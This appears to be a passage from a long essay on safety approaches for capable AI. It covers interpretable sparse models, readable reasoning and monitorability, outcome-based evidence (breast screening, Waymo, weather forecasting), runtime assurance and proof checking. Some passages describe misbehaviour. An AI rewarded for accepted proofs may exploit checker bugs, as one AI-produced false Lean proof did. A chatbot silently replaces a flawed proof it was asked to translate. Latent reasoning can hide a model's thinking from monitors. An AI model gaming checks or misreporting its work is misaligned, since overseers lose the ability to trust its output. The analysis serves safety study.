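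The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit here is a set of neurons and other small parts, with the connections between them. The model still performed well when they set every part outside the circuit to its average value, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

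The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

The researchers predicted a failure by studying another circuit, which determines how many brackets the model puts at the end of a list. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should weaken the signal and cause a mistake. When the researchers tried long lists, the model made the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An engineer would like to find faults in a safety-critical system this way, instead of waiting for a test to reveal them.

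Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model, but they hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in stronger ones.

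A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. The researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. That could help people understand what a model does outside the tasks they have chosen to study, but explaining each weight is still far from explaining the whole model.

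### Limiting what the system does

Two other proposals would make AI easier to check by restricting the kind of system that is built. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. Companies could instead provide many separate services, including services that design other services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. People could test a translation service on translation and examine what it passed to the next service.

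The main objection is that a general agent may be more useful. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that choose their own actions would outperform systems that only answer requests. Drexler's picture also looks less natural now that one language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions.

Drexler replied in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that people can divide the work even if the underlying model is general. One copy proposes plans, other copies criticise them, a person chooses, and further copies carry out limited steps. This keeps the important decisions where people can see them. However, copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Critics from different developers would be more useful.

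Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to invent modern neural networks, made a more radical proposal with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions using all the plausible theories, weighted by their probability:

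P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a theory with a 70% probability of being true gives a drug a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while a rival theory with a 30% probability gives it a 40% chance. The system would report a risk of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%, and a doctor might wrongly consider the drug safe.

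A person could still turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out each answer. Many customers would want to do this, because they buy AI to get things done. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to check another system's proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm. Customers could then keep their agents, but an owner could still remove the check. Like Drexler's services, the Scientist AI would need its own track record before anyone could call it proven.

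### Competition between developers

A developer who accepts a less capable design may lose customers to one who doesn't. Several experts told Kahn they were less afraid of Astra itself than of other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer reasoning that nobody can read, because rivals can train models on written reasoning.

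How serious this is depends on how much capability or computing power developers must give up to make models inspectable. Written reasoning spread quickly because it made models more capable, so at first developers gave up nothing by using it. If latent reasoning turns out to be only slightly better, a company could keep its models readable and still compete, but it couldn't if a readable design needed 100 times the computing power.

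Buyers in safety-critical fields could also insist on models that can be inspected. If a regulator required this for medical AI, developers would no longer gain an advantage in that market by leaving it out. But most developers build one general model for all their customers, and hospitals are a small share of those customers, so hospitals might find no leading model on sale that meets the requirement.

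Pachocki therefore wants safety standards that apply to all developers, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist. Kokotajlo wants an industry standard for readable reasoning, with precise technical specifications. One possible specification is a limit on how much computation a model may do between tokens, since Pachocki has already described Astra in those terms. The limit would need regular revision, because better training lets models do more with the same depth.

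Europe has begun to build a reporting system. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the European Union's code of practice, this report goes to the EU's AI Office. Regulators will need some access of this kind to enforce any limit on architecture, because outsiders can't see how a company has built its model. The public, for example, first learned of Astra's looped layers from an anonymous source.

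## The case for choosing the more capable system

Regulators could also judge an AI system only by its results. On this view, a hospital should use whichever system leaves its patients healthiest, even if nobody can explain how it works. If the cautious choice misses a tumour that a more capable system would have found, it has harmed the patient.

The harm from delaying a more capable system is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people it would have saved, whereas investigators can identify those a new machine kills. Advocates of the more capable system want both groups to count equally.

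### Testing what nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex London made a well-known version of this argument for medicine in 2019. He thinks people expect experts to explain their decisions because some experts, such as structural engineers, can. An engineer can calculate why a bridge will stand because nearly all the causes are known, whereas many causes in medicine are unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for more than fifty years, though how it does so is still uncertain.

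Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting good explanations. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong, but by then many women had had a more drastic operation than they needed.

London adds that a doctor's judgement is itself a kind of black box. Doctors often can't say exactly how they weighed a patient's age against her other illnesses, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. A hospital can at least run a computer model on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes.

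London would therefore treat an AI system much like a drug. Developers would test it for a particular task against the best alternative, and doctors would use it only for that task. He thinks the pneumonia model's problem was that nobody had tested it for deciding who should get extra care. He suspects that readable models make this kind of mistake more tempting, because a doctor who sees a plausible pattern may take it for a cause.

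This is a good argument against demanding explanations for their own sake. But the pneumonia researchers found the problem by reading a rule, while a trial would probably have revealed it only after some patients were harmed.

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods of explaining black boxes are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. They think thorough validation, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, protects patients more directly, and they warn against requiring explanations. Rudin also has a low opinion of these explanations, but she would get rid of the black box instead.

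Explanations could even do harm if they make bad advice more convincing. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi presented research showing that experts rated medical advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but that it influenced them just as much. Ghassemi still wants auditors to use explanations to look for flaws. She thinks doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs.

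Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit these criticisms and disagree with them in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

A more practical problem is that hospitals often do much less testing than London and Ghassemi have in mind. According to *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), researchers rarely study whether a model is useful once doctors have it, so a check on outside data ends up as the final test. The proposed remedy is for hospitals to keep checking the model locally.

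### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is much closer to what London asks for. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026).

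The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Many are aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
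| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that AI didn't increase these cancers by more than 20%. They narrowly succeeded, as the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

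The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, if ever. Finding a cancer two years early can save a woman's life, but some cancers grow so slowly that treating them does only harm. The trial doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind, or whether fewer women will die.

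Even so, the trial is strong evidence for using the system in Swedish screening. Screening with it was at least roughly as good as the old method and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters because Sweden is short of them. Nobody had to explain how the AI arrived at its scores. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial isn't evidence for letting the AI work alone.

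### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has no randomised trial, but it has a very large record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are its crash rates per million miles, with the company's estimates for human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
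|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag released in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

For serious injuries, this means about three crashes instead of 58. The company counts every crash that meets the definition, whoever was at fault.

The human crash rate is harder to calculate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Waymo divides the number of crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes. For injuries, it also adjusts for the 32% of crashes that people don't report to the police. That adjustment raises the human rate, but without it the reduction would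 still be about 74%.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside comparison is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. They read the official reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and kept only those for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police, about a fifth of the total. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

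The researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods rest on quite different assumptions.

The results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Both found that Waymo's cars did much better, by 90% using the first estimate and 76% using the second. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

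Neither comparison shows how safe the cars would be on freeways. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful driver. The average is the right comparison only if the taxi replaces a typical driver.

There is much less evidence on deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the engineer Philip Koopman accused Waymo of claiming to save lives when nobody yet knew whether it did. Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week at the time and has driven far more since, but it agrees that it still hasn't driven enough to compare deaths alone. At the 2016 national rate, only about three people would have died over 271 million miles of human driving.

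Some critics think a good average safety record would not be enough to justify using a system. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the objection that a drug company can't excuse a death in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. This is a fair complaint about consent, because pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part. It is weaker as an argument about safety, since regulators approve drugs that kill a few patients if they save many more.

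### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting may be the best place to judge a system by its results, because forecasts can be checked within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long used a model that calculates the weather from the laws of physics, and it now also runs a neural network called AIFS. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that a model of this kind learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time to the next. It then uses each forecast as the starting point for the following one.

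ECMWF began running its AI forecasting model, AIFS, beside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025, and reported that AIFS used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are now 5% to 15% lower on most measures, up to 15 days ahead. AIFS also predicts rain up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy.

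The centre still considers the physics-based model "indispensable" for fine detail. That model divides the world into squares about 9 km across, compared with 31 km for AIFS. AIFS is substantially better at predicting a tropical cyclone's path, but tends to underestimate its strength. The early machine-learned models had a related fault, producing weather maps that were too smooth. Training a model to keep its average error low encourages this, because when a storm might hit either of two places, predicting moderate wind in both gives a lower average error than predicting a violent storm in one.

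A model can have the lowest average error and still be worse on the most dangerous days. ECMWF avoids this problem by running both its physics-based model and its AI model, AIFS, and it upgraded both in 2026. Few hospitals or car owners could easily run two systems, but AIFS takes so little computing power that ECMWF gives up very little by keeping it as a second source of forecasts.

### What a delay costs

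Suppose a new driving system would have half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, or 1,490 per billion miles. If the system would replace a billion miles of human driving a year, each year of delay would mean 745 more injury crashes.

Now suppose the new system also has a small chance of a very large failure. A faulty software update might, for example, make half of a fleet of 20,000 cars crash and injure someone. In general, the number of extra harms caused by a delay is

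T × (rhM − pC)

where T is the length of the delay in years, h is the present rate of harm per mile, M is the miles driven each year, r is the share of harms that the new system prevents, p is the yearly chance of the large failure and C is the number of harms it would cause. With C at 10,000, a one-year delay has these effects:

| Yearly chance of the large failure | Expected effect of waiting one year |
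|---|---|
| 0 | 745 more injury crashes |
| 1% | 645 more |
| 5% | 245 more |
| 10% | 255 fewer |

Waiting is better when the yearly chance is above about 7.5%. If C were ten times larger, the threshold would be ten times lower.

A delay can also be useful if engineers spend it finding the fault. At a yearly chance of 5%, a one-year delay that removed the danger would add 245 injury crashes once and prevent an average of 500 every year afterwards, making up for the added crashes in about six months. At 1%, this would take about six and a half years. If engineers would learn just as much with the system in use, there is less reason to wait.

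Waymo answers people who want to wait for perfect self-driving cars by citing a RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The formula gives the same result when p is very small. Anyone who uses this argument therefore needs a better reason than a low crash rate to think p is small.

### Rare and shared failures

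The main objection to choosing the more capable system is that trials and crash records measure average performance under conditions like those already encountered. They are poor at detecting failures that are very rare or that affect many people at once.

Every mile that Waymo drives adds evidence about ordinary crashes, but a fault in software that every car shares may show up only once across the whole fleet. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. Even if its software had never changed, six years without a disaster would leave the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of one at about 39%. Bringing that bound down to 7.5% would take about 39 disaster-free years in total. The real chance is probably far lower than 39%, but the evidence for that has to come from how Waymo designs and tests its software, and driving more miles each year hardly helps.

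Waymo has already had faults that affected its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November. One recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled to them. The other followed 11 incidents in less than six weeks in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Nobody was hurt, but California banned Waymo from its freeways because the cars kept driving into areas where people were working.

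Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo could take every car off the freeways at once, and no one can do that with bad human drivers. Human experts can also fail together. Surgeons performed needlessly drastic breast operations for decades because they had all learned the same theory, and it took clinical trials to stop them. A fair comparison has to include the old method's shared mistakes, which people tend to overlook because they are used to them.

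The danger of shared failures is a fairly weak objection to AI in breast screening. A mistake about one mammogram affects one woman, and a radiologist still looks at the image. A bad update could affect thousands of women, and their interval cancers might take two years to appear, but a hospital could notice the problem much sooner if the share of mammograms with high risk scores suddenly changed. The objection is also weak for everyday weather forecasts, which forecasters can check against the actual weather and a second model.

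It is stronger for record-breaking storms, because there are few or no past examples to learn from or test on. It is also strong where someone may attack the system, since an attacker looks for the unusual inputs that a trial would leave out. Driverless taxis are in between, because their ordinary crashes are frequent enough to measure, but a fault shared across the fleet does more damage as the fleet grows. A company with 100,000 cars therefore needs better evidence about such faults than one with 4,000.

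The objection is strongest for systems like nuclear reactor controls. Serious accidents are so rare there that a more capable system and a less capable one could both run for decades without an accident, and their records would give no reason to prefer either.

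## The case for putting a simple safeguard around a complex system

If a plant owner can't tell from two accident-free records which reactor controller is safer, they may not have to choose between them. With runtime assurance, the more capable controller could run the reactor day to day, with a small, proven safeguard ready to take over.

A simple safeguard can also reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. Suppose a complex controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguard fails to stop one in 10,000 of those mistakes. If the safeguard is equally likely to fail on any mistake, there will be one accident every 10 million hours on average. Testing the whole system would take about 30 million accident-free hours to support that figure directly. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours without a dangerous mistake by the controller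 and 30,000 successful trials of the safeguard. But those trials have to include the kinds of mistake the controller actually makes, and engineers may not know those in advance.

### How Simplex works

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) explains that it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

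People already depend on components that no one can verify, as Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. After major surgery, some patients can press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can prove that a patient in pain will use the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe no matter how often the patient presses it.

Simplex pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have proved safe and a small switching program that they have proved correct. The proofs use two definitions, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out. A state is admissible if it is within all the safety limits. It is recoverable if the simple controller could keep the system within those limits from then on. A car doing 70 miles an hour a metre from a wall is in an admissible state because it hasn't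 hit anything yet, but that state is not recoverable.

At each step, the complex controller proposes a command, and the switching program calculates where that command could take the system before the next check. If the system would still be recoverable, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over. The switching program doesn't have to check whether the command is a good one. Sha would reject any command that might make the system unstable, but "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt".

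Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a person, but they must make sure that its faults can't corrupt the other two parts and that those parts always run in time.

According to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability depends more on having one simple, reliable component for the critical functions than on how diverse the versions of a program are. Versions written by separate teams often fail on the same inputs.

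Sha's best real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for it and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's. The 747's control laws had been in use for over 25 years and engineers understood them well, so keeping them in the secondary controller allowed Boeing to use the more capable design. The newer controller is supposed to keep the 777 in conditions where the older one could still stabilize it.

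### Stopping before a wall

Take a car driving towards a wall. If its speed is v and its brakes slow it at a steady rate b, it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. With d as the distance left, the car is recoverable if

v²/2b ≤ d

At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If the simple controller starts braking 41 metres from the wall, the car stops a metre short of it.

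The switching program can't wait until exactly 40 metres, because the complex controller might accelerate before the next check. If it can accelerate at up to a, and the checks are t seconds apart, the condition for letting it continue is

(v + at)²/2b ≤ d − vt − at²/2

The left side is the stopping distance at the higher speed the car might reach, and the right side is the distance that would be left. These are the distances at which the brakes must take over at 20 metres per second if a is 3:

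| Time between checks | Braking rate b | Brakes take over at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5 (dry road) | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 (dry road) | 56.6 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.5 (wet road) | 84.4 m |

Frequent checks let the complex controller do more, but a wrong figure for the brakes can cause a crash. If the engineers assumed a dry road and the road was wet, the car would start braking 43.2 metres from the wall and still hit it at about 13.6 metres per second, or 30 miles an hour. They could assume the road was always wet, but then the car would start braking about twice as far from the wall as it usually needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current research. Quick approximate checks are only as good as the calculations behind them, and a restrictive calculation makes the system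 overcautious.

The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft and pulls up, a manoeuvre its designers chose in advance.

Engineers can sometimes do without a proven fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In the paper's simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The program that predicts where the aircraft will go must then be correct, because safety depends on it instead of on the fallback.

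### Aircraft collision avoidance

A safeguard can also become too complicated to trust. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one gets too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they had a computer calculate the best advice from a model of how aircraft move.

The computer gives each possible piece of advice a cost, Q:

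Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the advice and C is its immediate cost, which is very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alarm. The rest of the formula is the average future cost, which weights each possible next situation s′ by its probability P and assumes that the system then gives the best available advice. The computer works backwards from the end of an encounter and stores the results in a table, so the aircraft only has to look up the advice with the lowest cost.

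ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, relies on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. They need only about 3 megabytes, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that their complexity left the design without a proof that it would prevent collisions.

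Many researchers then proved properties of the networks' individual outputs. For example, they proved that the networks will command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But a sensible turn can still lead to a collision half a minute later, depending on how the drone moves and what the networks command next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, all of which made the system's task easier. They started from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the drone could have got there from outside the system's range of ten nautical miles. They rounded the positions, speeds and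 headings to keep the number of cases finite.

The method usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, caused the same collisions. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned it back. In another, the networks' advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the other aircraft's bearing had passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

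With rounded inputs, Bak and Tran could prove safety when the drone flew at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. They could prove it for only one range of drone speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and that proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. When they tried speeds slightly below that range, they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Ordinary simulation would have missed much of this. Batches of 1.5 million random encounters averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude gap was closing, they averaged 0.07, so most batches contained none.

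These networks were an early prototype, and they might still prevent far more collisions than they cause. Bak and Tran object that the usual measure, total collisions with and without the system, hides the ones the system causes. They suggest rounding a network's inputs, usually with only a small loss of performance, so that it behaves like a large table. Engineers can then check every entry, whatever the network's architecture.

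### Proof checking

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Sha's example is sorting a list. An unverified program sorts quickly, but it can only rearrange the items. A simple checker then goes through the list once to make sure it is in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, a slow but verified one sorts the list instead. For a million items, the checker makes about a million comparisons, while the slow program might need 500 billion.

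Mathematical proofs have the same property. An AI can write a proof by methods nobody understands, as long as it writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the proof fails the check, people can decline to believe the theorem, which is a very safe fallback.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI used this method to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs about

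2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, and for large enough n this is less than 2^(cn) for every such c. Lean verified a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Lance Fortnow, an expert in this field, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not checked the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Besides Lean, he was relying on Anthropic's own published refutation and on simpler proofs that two researchers had already posted.

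A person has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one everybody cares about. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement was correct for the weaker bound. He also found that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. The theorem is true and important, but the algorithm is useless in practice, and a Lean check alone doesn't show that.

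Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes a wrongly translated theorem as a bigger worry than a bug in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that translated proofs can go wrong too. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot wrote a correct proof instead, without saying so.

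They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the paper required four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version required five. The theorem still holds, but anyone who relies on an intermediate result from the paper has to check that Lean verified the same result. A safety engineer would need to take the same care with a long report that ends in a checked theorem.

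The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 someone used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a fault in the kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers released a fix an hour after someone reported it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that a separately written checker didn't have that fault but had another, and a single false proof could exploit both.

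A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger such a bug. But an AI rewarded for every accepted proof might find one, so the checker needs protection from the system it checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug fixed that month, which a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so following Sha's rule of keeping the complex part separate from the simple one would have prevented the exploit. A small kernel is still much easier to repair than the AI that writes the proofs.

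### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of checking to the physical world. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would do, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the car, the world model would include the braking rate, and the specification would be never to touch the wall. The verifier would prove that the car always keeps enough distance to stop, though the AI itself could remain a black box.

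They rank the possible versions of each part. A world model might be a black-box simulator, a model that human experts have fully audited, or one derived rigorously from the laws of physics. A specification might be only the intuitions of human judges, or it might cover everything people could want. Bak and Tran's work on drones has all three parts in a limited form, because they wrote down how aircraft move, defined a near-collision, and checked every case.

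The case for putting a simple safeguard around a complex system rests partly on the history of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But London uses bridges as an example of a field where engineers know nearly all the causes. It is much less clear that anyone could write down the causes that matter in a hospital.

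In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the problem of showing that an AI is safe remains, and that the proposal has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that this is possible in many cases, because biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules and nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

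Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that the proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is honest, but the resulting guarantee can be very weak. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

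They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, an accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be so, but the model could be inside the AI, in a form no person can audit. They themselves doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, so they would have the verifier allow for everything a person might plausibly do instead of predicting what the person will do. A car built this way might drive very slowly past every pedestrian in case one jumped into the road.

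Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can argue about whether 5 is the right braking rate. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* similarly argues that once a program is proven to match its specification, an attacker can exploit only the gap between the specification and the world, or physical details that the proof left out.

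The verifier now looks like the easiest of the three parts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, but someone still has to write the specification in formal language. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) warns that when a language model translates a rule from ordinary language into logic, the translation is hard to verify independently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong.

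### What aviation and nuclear regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept this kind of arrangement for ordinary software. In one of Sha's examples, the flight control system as a whole must meet the highest certification level. The autopilot is certified to that level, but it takes commands from a guidance system that can be certified only to a lower level because it is so complex.

The rules for AI in aviation are still unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2), but not the most autonomous systems (Level 3), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation,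 and it expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) described its approach as centred on people and based on risk. Its latest technical guidance was still a proposal.

In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators (ONR, NRC and CNSC) published the first international joint principles on AI from nuclear regulators, according to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024). Their paper is explicitly neither a set of requirements nor guidance. MeriTalk reports that it recommends continuous monitoring and a modular approach, and calls the pace of AI "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

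Later work has moved closer to runtime assurance. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency thought using AI to monitor plants in real time could be very valuable but found it hard to justify technically. They wanted to work out what to expect of "safety envelopes", the limits within which an AI may operate, and concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with more serious consequences.

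A company that wants a neural network to control a reactor has no finished AI rule to follow in these countries. It would have to make its case under the general rules on proven practice, and that case would probably rely heavily on a simple shutdown system that works whatever the network does.

### Where a simple safeguard fails

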